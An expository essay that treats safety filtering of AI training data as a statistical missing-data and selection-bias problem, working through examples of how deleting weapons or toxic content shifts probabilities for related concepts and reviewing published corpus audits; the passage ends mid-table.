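# How deleting a category from training data distorts related concepts: safety filtering as a missing-data problem

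## What safety filters delete, and how statisticians classify missing data

Safety filtering means deleting certain kinds of text or images from a dataset before training an AI model on it. Developers of language models and image generators use it to keep out material such as weapons instructions, sexual images and abusive language. They reason that a user may get around a model's refusals but can't extract information the model never learned.

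Deletion also has side effects because of how training works. A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The probabilities it learns follow the frequencies in the text. An image generator learns something similar about which pictures go with which captions.

On the open web, the word "anthrax" appears in pages about biological weapons, veterinary advice about cattle, news reports about the poisoned letters of 2001, and reviews of a thrash-metal band from New York. If a developer deletes the weapons pages, and many of the veterinary pages are deleted with them because they look similar, reviews of the band make up a larger share of what is left. A model trained on the remaining text could learn that anthrax is mainly a musical topic, even though the developer didn't intend to teach it that.

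In this example, the *filter* is the rule or classifier that selects pages for deletion. Weapons content is the *deleted category*, and the pages that remain are the *kept corpus*. Cattle disease is a *neighbouring concept*, meaning one that often occurs alongside the deleted category or resembles it, but that the filter does not target.

### How a filter works

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as a mix of simple rules and trained classifiers. The rules include lists of blocked web domains and counts of forbidden words, and the classifiers sort documents by their content.

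*Deep Ignorance*, a study of biological-weapons knowledge by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, contains one of the fuller public descriptions of a filter. The filter first searches each document for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the subject. About 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass. The search takes almost no computation, but it is crude, since a veterinary manual and a weapons manual share a lot of vocabulary. Documents that fail it therefore go to a small language model that the researchers trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering more than 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

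A classifier usually gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for deletion. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Different thresholds produced different trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

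Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of producing the score. The one that needed the least compute counted how densely a document mentioned names from a list of hazardous things. The most accurate in preliminary tests had a large language model judge each document against written criteria, but this needed far too much compute for a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model instead. They had no labelled documents for these tests, so they had a language model write harmless and harmful ones. When they added the top-ranked method as a second check on real documents, it made the filter worse, possibly because real web pages differ from the invented ones. People who build a filter may therefore have only a rough idea of which documents it will remove.

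### Why filters tend to delete too much

The deleted category is normally rare, so even an accurate filter can delete mostly harmless documents. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents contain dangerous material, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would delete 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten deletions would be mistakes. If the developer then lowers the threshold to catch 99%, and the false alarm rate rises to 3%, the filter removes another 40 dangerous documents and roughly another 20,000 harmless ones.

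A developer could easily think this trade-off worthwhile. The model might learn from one overlooked document exactly what the filter was meant to keep out, whereas losing 20,000 harmless documents removes only 2% of the collection, and developers can usually find more text to replace them. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it contained as many examples as the unfiltered one.

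EleutherAI's researchers also came to think that deleting too little is a more common problem than deleting too much, after their word list alone removed about 10% of the training data with little damage to most general benchmarks. This is about the most direct public explanation of why thresholds lean towards deletion. Developers do not seem to have published a policy of favouring deletion, so the explanation rests mostly on their incentives.

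The harmless documents that a classifier flags by mistake are the ones that look most like its target, so the losses are concentrated in neighbouring concepts rather than spread randomly across the dataset. Replacing these documents with other text restores the dataset's size but leaves its composition skewed. A general benchmark may not detect this if few of its questions cover the affected subjects. To check for the problem, Chen and colleagues tested chemistry and biology separately, because those subjects are closest to what they were deleting.

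### What developers disclose

The main developers report that they filter training data but publish very little about how. Most public details come from system cards (or model cards), the documents companies release with a new model to describe its training and safety testing.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that flags disallowed content, to keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. Its only example of such content is sexual material involving minors. A similar sentence in the 2026 card for GPT-5.6 mentions only the classifiers. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped that sentence too. The data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose given is reducing personal information.

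OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before, also says that the company filtered text, images, audio and video for "quality and safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The summary doesn't say how much any of this filtering removed.

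Anthropic gives even less detail. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions "deduplication and classification" but does not specify what the classifiers look for. Chen and colleagues describe their experiment in much more detail, but they do not say that Anthropic builds its released models this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names some categories, namely pornographic, violent and child-abuse material, which the company filters case by case. The company's cards for later models mostly refer readers to earlier ones. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* points to the Gemini 3 Pro card for data processing, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) points to an earlier model's card for the training dataset.

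OpenAI published its summary because Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe their training content on an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the stated aim is to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Lawmakers were not mainly thinking of readers who want to know what a safety filter removed. Compliance is also patchy. Researchers in Dublin working on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found 80 summaries, many of them vague or incomplete, and could find none for another 46 models.

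The wider trend is towards less openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, three of which concern how a company processes its data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most of the companies scored in both years lost points.

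Outsiders generally cannot tell which documents a filter deleted from a released model's training data, how many it deleted, or what else those documents contained. The most direct evidence on side effects therefore has to come from open datasets and from experiments in which researchers built the filter themselves.

### Three ways for an answer to go missing

Statisticians have long dealt with incomplete data, mostly in surveys and medical trials. Their standard classification goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin and is the basis of a textbook he later wrote with Roderick Little, *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data*. The classification sorts missing data by why they are missing, because the reason determines how far the remaining data can be trusted.

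A hypothetical survey asks 1,000 people for their age and income. The half who are under 40 earn £30,000 on average and the older half earn £50,000, so the true average is £40,000. Everyone gives their age, but some do not report their income.

Suppose first that a printing fault leaves the income question off a random tenth of the forms. Those incomes are *missing completely at random*, which means that whether an answer is missing has nothing to do with the person's income, age or anything else. The survey loses some precision, but the average should still be close to £40,000.

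Now suppose that half of the older people skip the question, and that among people of the same age, skipping is unrelated to income. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends only on things the survey still records, in this case age. The name is misleading, since the missing answers follow an obvious pattern. The average of the answers received is now about £36,700, which is too low. Because half of the older group answered, the statistician can correct this by counting each of their answers twice, which brings the average back to £40,000.

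The problem is harder when high earners skip the question because they are high earners. Their incomes are *missing not at random*, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Counting the older respondents twice no longer solves the problem, because the older people who answered are the poorer ones. The statistician also cannot tell from the completed forms which of the last two situations applies, because that would require knowing the incomes people withheld.

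*Reweighting* means making some remaining items count for more, so that they stand in for similar missing ones. *Imputation* means filling a gap with an estimate or a substitute, such as the typical income of people of the same age and occupation. *Overlap*, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of item has some chance of being kept. If nobody over 40 had answered, there would be no older respondents to reweight.

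### From questionnaires to training data

Survey researchers distinguish between a form that is never returned and one that is returned with a blank. Deleting a document from a corpus is like losing the whole form, because every harmless sentence in it is lost too, while deleting only the offending tokens is like leaving a blank, because the surrounding words remain. Most filters work on whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering tokens instead, because doing so removes as much unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities.

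The three kinds of missingness also apply to training data. If a developer trains on a random half of a corpus, the other half is missing completely at random. If the developer keeps a random fifth of the forum posts and a random four-fifths of the encyclopedia articles, the rest is missing at random, as long as there is a record of how many documents each source held. A safety filter deletes documents because of their contents, which are then absent from the kept corpus. The deleted text is therefore missing not at random for anyone who has only the kept corpus, which is also all that the model is trained on.

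The developer knows more about the missing data than survey statisticians usually do, because it chose the filtering rule and can record the score of every document, deleted or not. Those scores fully explain which documents were deleted, so the data are technically missing at random. This helps less than it might, because a strict threshold destroys overlap, meaning that no surviving document has the same score as a deleted one. A document's *keep probability*, the chance that a document with its features survives the filter, is one below the cut-off and zero above it.

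Grouping documents by topic instead of by score makes reweighting more feasible, because some documents on a topic may survive the filter. Perhaps 60% of the veterinary pages on anthrax would remain, for example. But the surviving pages are likely to be the ones that looked least like weapons manuals, and they may contain less about spores and infection than the deleted pages did. The more this difference matters, the less well the surviving pages can represent the deleted ones.

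Unlike a statistician, who would like to recover all the missing incomes in a survey, a developer wants to recover only some of what the filter removed. A repair has to restore neighbouring concepts, such as veterinary knowledge, without restoring the weapons knowledge, so a perfect reconstruction of the original data would count as a failure.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of this approach already exist in statistics and machine learning, but the two literatures have had little to do with each other. Statisticians have classified the ways data can be missing and developed methods to correct for it. Machine-learning researchers have studied what filters remove and have trained pairs of models, one with the deleted data and one without.

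No published study appears to have applied the full set of missing-data tools to safety filtering. The closest is probably a paper on causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of training data as an intervention whose effects one can estimate. They warn that this choice can introduce selection bias, for example when a toxicity filter removes a disproportionate amount of text written in dialect. They also discuss data missing not at random, but for a later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and some of the comparisons are missing. For the training corpus, they instead propose a model that predicts performance from the mix of sources, so that developers don't have to retrain for every candidate mix.

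## How deletion changes the probabilities of what remains

A language model learns how likely one thing is given another, such as how likely a page is to be about farming if it contains the word "pathogen". Deleting documents changes these probabilities. Anyone who knows how often the filter keeps each kind of document can calculate the change.

### The basic calculation

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus mention "pathogen", and each is about outbreak control, laboratory methods or farming. A filter for biological-weapons content deletes 10% of the outbreak documents, 80% of the laboratory documents and 5% of the farming documents.

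| Topic | Before | Share | Keep probability | After | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak control | 400 | 40% | 0.90 | 360 | 51% |
| Laboratory methods | 300 | 30% | 0.20 | 60 | 9% |
| Farming | 300 | 30% | 0.95 | 285 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 0.705 | 705 | 100% |

The filter deleted 15 farming documents, yet farming's share of the "pathogen" documents rose from 30% to 40% because the filter kept 95% of the farming documents but only 70.5% of the "pathogen" documents overall. A topic's share rises if its keep probability is above the overall average and falls if it is below.

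In symbols, with *a* for the word "pathogen", *b* for a topic and a vertical bar for "given":

P(b | a, kept) = P(b | a) × P(kept | a, b) / P(kept | a)

For laboratory methods, this comes to 30% × 0.20 / 0.705, or about 9%. The formula is a form of Bayes' rule, so it holds for any filter and any pair of concepts. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) uses the same equation. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when a record's content affects whether it enters the dataset.

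How much text a filter deletes matters less than how the deletions are spread across topics. If the filter deleted 80% of the documents on every topic, the remaining 200 would still split 40/30/30. But the 295 deletions in the example would change the shares just as much if they were only 0.03% of a corpus of a million documents. A developer who reports that a filter removed a tiny fraction of the corpus has therefore said little about its side effects.

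### When a probability survives

P(b | a) stays the same if, among documents containing *a*, the filter keeps the same fraction whatever *b* is. For example, deleting a random 70% of the "pathogen" documents would not change the split between topics, apart from chance variation. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that if the fraction kept depends on *b*, no method can recover the original P(b | a) from the kept data alone without further assumptions.

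Randomly deleting documents that contain a word can make the word rarer within a topic without much changing the mix of topics among the documents that still contain it. Suppose the corpus contains 5,000 farming documents, 300 of which (6%) mention "pathogen". If we randomly delete 70% of all "pathogen" documents, the word appears in only about 2% of the remaining farming documents. A model would still learn correctly what "pathogen" documents are about, but it would assign the word too low a probability in documents about farming.

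*Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in a model that predicts missing values in tables of data. The model learns by hiding some of the known values and trying to predict them, much as a language model learns to predict words. In one example, a table has two columns of zeros and ones that usually agree. The left column is always complete, but the right one is much more likely to have an entry when the left one is 1. The model can safely learn to predict the right column from the left, but not the reverse. In the complete data, a 0 on the right means an 80% chance of a 0 on the left. If the right-hand entry were present in 90% of rows with a 1 on the left and 10% of rows with a 0 on the left, that chance would appear to be only 31%.

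### The change in association scores

The *association score* of two concepts is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Before filtering, it is log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]. Filtering multiplies the probability of the pair by P(kept | a, b) / P(kept), and it multiplies the probability of *a* by P(kept | a) / P(kept), with a matching factor for *b*. Putting these together gives the change in the score:

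log[ P(kept | a, b) × P(kept) / ( P(kept | a) × P(kept | b) ) ]

The score falls when the filter deletes the combination more heavily than its treatment of each concept separately would suggest.

To continue the example, suppose the corpus has 100,000 documents and the filter keeps 98% of them, including 1,675 of the 2,000 on laboratory methods and 4,938 of the 5,000 on farming. Before filtering, "pathogen" and laboratory methods occur together 15 times as often as chance would predict, but afterwards only 5 times as often. For "pathogen" and farming, the figure rises from 6 times to 8. The filter has therefore weakened one harmless association and strengthened another.

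Selection distorts another measure of association, the odds ratio, less easily. The odds ratio compares the odds of *b* in documents that contain *a* with the odds in documents that don't. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the conditions under which selection leaves it unchanged. One example is a medical study that recruits people because they already have a disease. The sample greatly exaggerates how common the disease is, but the odds ratio between the disease and a possible cause stays correct.

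More generally, deletion leaves the odds ratio unchanged if the keep probability is a number that depends only on *a* multiplied by a number that depends only on *b*. A crude filter that gave each suspicious word its own independent chance of triggering deletion would meet this condition. Most classifiers would not, because they respond to combinations of words. Developers would usually want this behavior, since "culture" and "spread" are suspicious together but not separately.

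### What this means for predicting the next word

Filtering leaves a language model's next-word probabilities unchanged if, given the text so far, the chance that the filter keeps the document doesn't depend on the next word. A document-level filter rarely meets this condition because it evaluates the whole document, including the words the model has yet to predict.

Suppose that documents containing the phrase "the laboratory grew the bacteria to" continue with "make a vaccine" 60% of the time, "test an antibiotic" 30% of the time and "make a weapon" 10% of the time. The filter keeps 80% of the vaccine documents, 95% of the antibiotic documents and 10% of the weapon documents. In the kept corpus, the probabilities become about 62%, 37% and 1%. The developer wanted to make the weapon less likely, but the filter also unintentionally lowered the ratio of vaccines to antibiotics from 2 to about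 1.7.

Token-level filtering changes the probabilities less than document-level filtering does. If the developer hides only the forbidden continuation from the training objective, the probabilities of the other two rise to 67% and 33%, and their ratio stays at two to one. The model becomes overconfident in both because it cannot learn that a third continuation is missing, but it still gets their relative probabilities right. This assumes that the filter hides nothing else. If it also hides the word "vaccine" in some of these sentences, the formula applies again, with tokens in place of documents.

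A filter could avoid the problem by cutting each document off just after the first suspicious word. Whether a word survived would then depend only on the text before it, which the model also has, so predictions up to that point would be correct. Medical trials have a similar pattern called monotone dropout, in which patients leave and do not return. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses monotone dropout as a case that can count as missing at random. Cutting documents off this way would make a poor safety filter, though, because it would keep the first suspicious word in each document and any dangerous text before it.

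Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, offer some of the most direct evidence that models follow the frequencies in their training corpus. They trained models from scratch on four web corpora and measured how closely each corpus's word frequencies matched those of ten standard tests. On every test, models trained on a closer-matching corpus did better. All four corpora contained nearly all of the tests' vocabulary, so the closeness of the match depended on how often the words occurred.

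Corpora differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also experimented within single corpora. They ranked the documents by how much each improved the match with seven tests, then deleted the lowest-ranked 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Every model trained on the same amount of text. For one well-known corpus, accuracy on the seven tests rose at each step, almost linearly with the match. Average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

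This is good evidence that selecting documents changes what a model does well, even when no word disappears. But the researchers chose documents to help with particular tests, so we can't use their figures to estimate how large the effect of a safety filter would be. Models also generalise from related examples, so they may partly make up for what the remaining documents lack.

### How a filter makes unrelated words look related

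A filter can also create associations between words that were independent before filtering. A page containing both "fertiliser" and "timer" might be about a bomb or about watering a garden automatically. Suppose each word occurs in 20% of documents, independently of the other. Out of every 100 documents, 4 contain both words, 16 contain only "fertiliser", 16 contain only "timer" and 64 contain neither.

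Before filtering, "timer" appears in 20% of documents, whether or not they contain "fertiliser". If the filter deletes the four documents that contain both words, "timer" appears in none of the remaining documents with "fertiliser" but still in 20% of those without it, so each word now predicts the other's absence. Deleting only two of the four still lowers the chance of finding "timer" in a document with "fertiliser" from 20% to 11%.

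An audit that counts only single words would miss this kind of damage, because each word on its own remains almost as common as before. Singh and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a pair of coin tosses goes missing from the data whenever the two match. Among the remaining pairs, each coin still lands heads half the time, but anyone who sees one coin can now name the other with certainty.

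Causal researchers call this *collider bias* because their diagrams draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, and here the arrows from both words collide at the filter's decision. A classifier that adds up evidence from many words and deletes documents above a threshold produces the same bias without an explicit rule about pairs, because a remaining document that scores high on one word has less room to score high on another.

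*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024) describes a small simulation in which two unrelated quantities each contributed to a total, and only cases with a high total, about 5%, entered the dataset. Within the dataset, the two quantities were correlated. A safety filter usually does the opposite, deleting the few documents with high scores and keeping the rest, so its effect should be weaker. If two independent quantities follow the same bell curve, keeping only the top 5% of totals produces a correlation of about −0.76 between them, while deleting the top 5% produces one of about −0.11. The effect of a typical safety filter is therefore probably modest when averaged over a whole corpus, but it could still be large for the pairs of words that the filter flags.

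McMilin first ran tests on real language models in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022). The human sex ratio at birth hardly varies with the year, but people with Wikipedia biographies are a selected group, and women were once much less likely to be included. A model trained on such text might therefore link gender to dates. McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences about someone who "was a teenager" in a given year, with the pronoun blanked out. Both models gave more probability to female pronouns as the year moved from 1801 towards the present, and also for countries that ranked higher for gender equality.

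McMilin also compared RoBERTa with BERT. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not. When McMilin added the names of Reddit forums to the sentences, the association between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. This comparison came closer to isolating the cause, but the two models differ in other ways too, and many forum names already suggest a gender.

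McMilin's follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), found no clear sign that the effect depended on model size. The 2024 paper found much the same for models up to GPT-4 Turbo. Later training on instructions and human feedback appeared to matter more than size.

These tests show that the models had learned associations of the kind that selection would produce, but not that selection caused them. McMilin had no matching model trained on unselected text and had to assume how the data were generated. The selection also came from society and Wikipedia's editors, not from a safety filter. The simulation may be more useful for understanding filtering. The false association had a large effect on its predictions only when the input gave little indication of the answer, and hardly affected them when the input contained real information about it.

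### Is the deleted text really "missing not at random"?

The deleted documents count as "missing not at random" for an outsider, but not for a developer who has recorded the filter's scores. The classification differs because, as Mathur and colleagues stress, these labels always describe a particular set of variables, and only the developer's set includes the scores.

Part of the confusion comes from how "missing at random" is defined. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) documents that Rubin's original definition concerned the gaps that actually occurred in a dataset, but several later authors cited him for a stricter definition covering every pattern of gaps that could have occurred.

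Mathur and colleagues show that including an additional variable in a correction for missing data can introduce bias. For example, they looked at how people's sexual identity changed over time in a Swedish health study. Their analysis indicated that the correction for missing answers should leave out income, and that including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. A developer who corrected for every available feature of a document could make a similar mistake.

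The lack of overlap matters more to the developer than what the missing-data mechanism is called. Mathur and colleagues' results assume overlap, and a strict threshold eliminates it.

The developer still has the deleted documents, so it can count how many documents on each topic the filter kept, put the counts into the formula and calculate the exact change in the corpus for any pair of concepts. This requires no statistical assumptions, because the developer's records are complete and the text is missing only from the model's training data.

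### What happens when a generative model trains on data with gaps

In *Flow Matching with Missing Data*, Khan, Nahim and Ju (2026) studied a related problem in generative models. Flow matching trains a model to turn random noise into realistic data. It normally needs complete examples, so the researchers replaced each missing value with a random draw from the plausible values.

Filling in missing values with random draws provably works perfectly, whatever caused the gaps, if the draws come from the right distribution. That distribution must account for both the observed values and the fact that the others are missing. If the data are missing at random, the fact that values are missing adds no information beyond the observed values and can be ignored. If they are missing not at random, it matters, and the observed data alone may not be enough to determine how.

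Khan and colleagues ran simulations in which missing values were filled with random draws that ignored why the values were missing. The training objective stayed within 0.2% of its correct value when data were missing completely at random or missing at random, but the error grew to nearly 5% when data were missing not at random. Replacing each missing value with its average preserved only 64% of the natural variation in the model's output, while random draws preserved at least 97%.

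The paper also derives the same formula as the one for "pathogen" for a model that learns to fill gaps by practising on values it can see. The researchers then simulated data in which the chance of a value being present varied more and more. The error in the learned probabilities rose to about 0.19 on their measure, but the overall training objective was off by only about 0.1%. An average over all the data can therefore hide a sizeable error in one set of probabilities, and a developer who looked only at a model's average loss could miss such an error caused by a safety filter.

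The comparison with filtering has limits, because these experiments concern tables with blank cells, which show that something is missing. Deleting whole documents from a corpus leaves no blanks, so a model trained on what remains has no sign that anything is gone and no surrounding values from which to guess it. Statisticians call such data *truncated*, and truncated data are generally harder to correct than data with visible gaps.

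### What the kept corpus cannot reveal

Someone who had only the filtered "pathogen" documents would find 360 on outbreaks, 60 on laboratory methods and 285 on farming, but could not tell whether a filter had deleted most of the laboratory documents or whether few people had written any. Bareinboim and colleagues' proof relies on pairs of situations like this, in which different original datasets leave identical data after filtering. Collecting more documents through the same filter would only give a more precise estimate of each topic's share of the filtered data, not its share of the original.

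Mohan and Pearl (2018) similarly show in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* that if people withhold their incomes because those incomes are high or low, no method can recover the true distribution from the survey answers alone, however large the survey. But they also show that some quantities can be recovered even when data are missing not at random, and that a little outside information can make others recoverable.

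One of their examples can be adapted to filtering. Suppose that journals supply 80% of the "pathogen" documents on laboratory methods and 30% of those on other topics. If the filter's decision depends only on whether a document is about laboratory methods, these percentages stay the same in the kept corpus, where an outsider can measure them. Now suppose the developer discloses that journals supplied 45% of all the "pathogen" documents before filtering. The outsider can then work out, without seeing any deleted documents, that 30% of the original "pathogen" documents were about laboratory methods, because no other share gives 45%.

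This depends on the filter treating journals and other sources alike within each topic. A real classifier probably doesn't, since it may rate technical writing in a journal as more dangerous than a forum post on the same subject. Still, the example suggests that developers could make their filters much easier to audit by publishing simple totals from the data before filtering.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a more general version, in which a biased sample can be combined with an unbiased outside source if both record the features that explain which items the selection kept. An unfiltered web crawl might serve as the outside source. Alternatively, survey researchers sometimes track down a random sample of the people who didn't respond, and a developer could similarly let auditors examine a random sample of the deleted documents. Even a few hundred could show whether a filter was removing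 mostly weapons manuals or mostly microbiology.

### Isn't this just selection bias?

These effects can largely be described as selection bias, though a machine-learning researcher might prefer "distribution shift", meaning any difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. The formula is ordinary probability theory, and Frauen and colleagues already use the term "selection bias" for the effects of filtering. They apply it to toxicity filters, filters that favour English, and the removal of duplicates, which changes how often a fact appears. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) describes missing-data diagrams as an alternative way of modelling selection bias.

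The advantages of the missing-data approach are mostly practical. "Distribution shift" means that two datasets differ, but doesn't specify why or in which direction. "Selection bias" identifies the cause. The missing-data literature also addresses whether the surviving items can stand in for the lost ones, and therefore whether to reweight what remains or find a substitute for what is gone. It covers deleted documents and deleted tokens in the same terms. Calling the problem selection bias instead would not change any of the calculations.

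I find a different objection more troubling for the word "distortion", which implies that the unfiltered corpus was right.

 

Web text is a selected sample of what people know and do, and it contains plenty of errors and exaggeration, so deleting sensational pages about anthrax could make a model more accurate on the subject. The formula measures only how far the probabilities move from those in the unfiltered corpus. Determining whether a particular change does harm requires testing what the model knows or can do.

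### Predictions

The calculations lead to several predictions that researchers can check.

Among harmless documents in the corpus, those that resemble the deleted category should have the highest removal rate. When two concepts look suspicious together, documents containing both should be removed at a higher rate than documents containing either one alone. Neighbouring concepts that the filter mostly spares, like farming in the example, should make up a larger share of the remaining corpus.

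If researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, the gap between them should be widest on subjects close to the deleted category and small or absent on broad tests. Deleting the same number of documents at random should not produce this pattern, so random deletion is a useful control.

The gap should also depend on the prompt. The two models should mostly agree when the prompt contains enough information to determine the answer. They should differ more on open-ended or ambiguous prompts, where a model has to rely on which things usually occur together.

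Adding more text from the same filter should not correct the distortion caused by deletion, although it may improve the model in other ways. Deleting individual tokens should distort neighbouring concepts less than deleting whole documents does, as long as the token filter is reasonably precise.

The account would be weaker if a filter greatly changed the frequencies around a harmless concept but the model trained on the kept corpus handled that concept just as well. The formula would then describe the corpus correctly but predict the model's behavior poorly.

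## Corpus audits: what disappears along with the target

Comparing a corpus before and after filtering is the most direct way to see what a filter does. The main published audits cover filters for toxic or sexual language in web text, because both the text and many of the filters are public. We can learn less from them about weapons filters, although the method would be the same.

### A word list applied to the web

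*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first of these audits. It covers C4, a corpus built from a 2019 copy of the web and used to train the language model T5. One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine.

The list deleted about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page has more chances to include a listed word, so a rule like this tends to delete longer pages, whatever their subject.

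To find out what the deleted pages were about, the researchers sorted a random 100,000 of them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. The other 69% included pages about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, but also some hate speech.

These proportions don't show how much the filter distorted each topic. Measuring that would require a deletion rate for each topic, but Dodge and colleagues grouped only the deleted pages by topic.

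A classifier guessed each page's dialect from its wording. The list deleted 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier and counted 447,032 pages of African American English before the word list was applied and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%. The dialect's share of the corpus fell by about a third, from 0.11% to 0.08%. The formula for keep probabilities predicts this drop, since the filter kept 63% of these pages and 92% of all pages.

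However, Deas and colleagues found that the classifier, which was trained on tweets, was often wrong about web pages. Three native speakers of African American English checked a sample and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages where the classifier's confidence was above 90%. Many of the pages they rejected were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true deletion rate for the dialect could therefore be higher or lower than 42%.

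The word list also seems to have changed which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn from less of the dialect and from a somewhat different version of it.

Newer filters have similar tendencies. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on another web corpus, and 13 gave African American English lower average scores than White-aligned English. The number of pages removed would depend on the threshold a developer sets. Dodge and colleagues recommended against filtering with word lists, but *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, still used them to remove adult content.

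### Mistakes and true co-occurrence

Dodge and colleagues also compared 22 identity terms and found that the list was most likely to delete pages mentioning sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". This could be because the list caught harmless pages by mistake, or because many of the pages were pornographic.

The researchers read samples of 50 deleted pages. Only 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Samples this small have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, but most of the deleted pages were probably ones the filter was meant to remove.

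A better classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem. Suppose that 1,000 pages contain the word "lesbian", of which 300 are pornographic and 700 are harmless. A filter deletes 290 of the pornographic pages and 80 of the harmless ones, so 22% of its deletions are mistakes. A perfect classifier would keep those 80 pages and delete the 10 pornographic ones the filter missed. It would still delete 300 of the 1,000 pages containing the word, because the word does appear in pornography.

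Classifier mistakes and true co-occurrence with the target both lower a concept's keep probability. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes, but it still removes documents that mention the concept alongside the target. A developer can reduce those losses only by deleting less of each document or by compensating for what is deleted. Some of those losses may be welcome, as with sensational pages about anthrax.

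The share of harmless documents among those removed varies a lot from filter to filter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. The check confirmed that rating for only 2.7% of them and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle hazardous chemicals. The researchers used the classifier to choose documents for added commentary, so a mistake did little harm. Deleting the flagged documents instead would remove many harmless ones, including some on chemical safety.

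Some developers accept filtering mistakes as part of the design. The filter for *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, deleted the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. If only 2% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least three-fifths of the deletions in that language would be mistakes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behavior, used a keyword filter that flagged 9.3% of the training data. The researchers accepted false alarms to miss as little as possible, and said the filter was probably unsuitable for real products.

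### Seven filters and four groups of people

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026; first released in 2025) is probably the broadest audit of safety filters so far. Stranisci and Hardmeier began by reading 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets, and found eight approaches to keeping out harmful text, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to lists of blocked websites and human review. Few developers had released enough code and data for anyone to repeat the filtering, and recent reports tended to describe it only in general terms. The reports for ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, mentioned no approach to keeping out harmful text.

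They then tested seven filters on text from an August 2024 web crawl. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, used software to find people's names, and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records facts such as gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions of people per sample. They grouped the mentions by gender and by whether the person was "Western" or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

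Two of the filters were word lists, one from C4 and one based on Hatebase, a collection of slurs. Three more were toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, profanity-check and a fastText model. The last two were quality filters, which keep text that resembles either Wikipedia or web pages linked on Reddit. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
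|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
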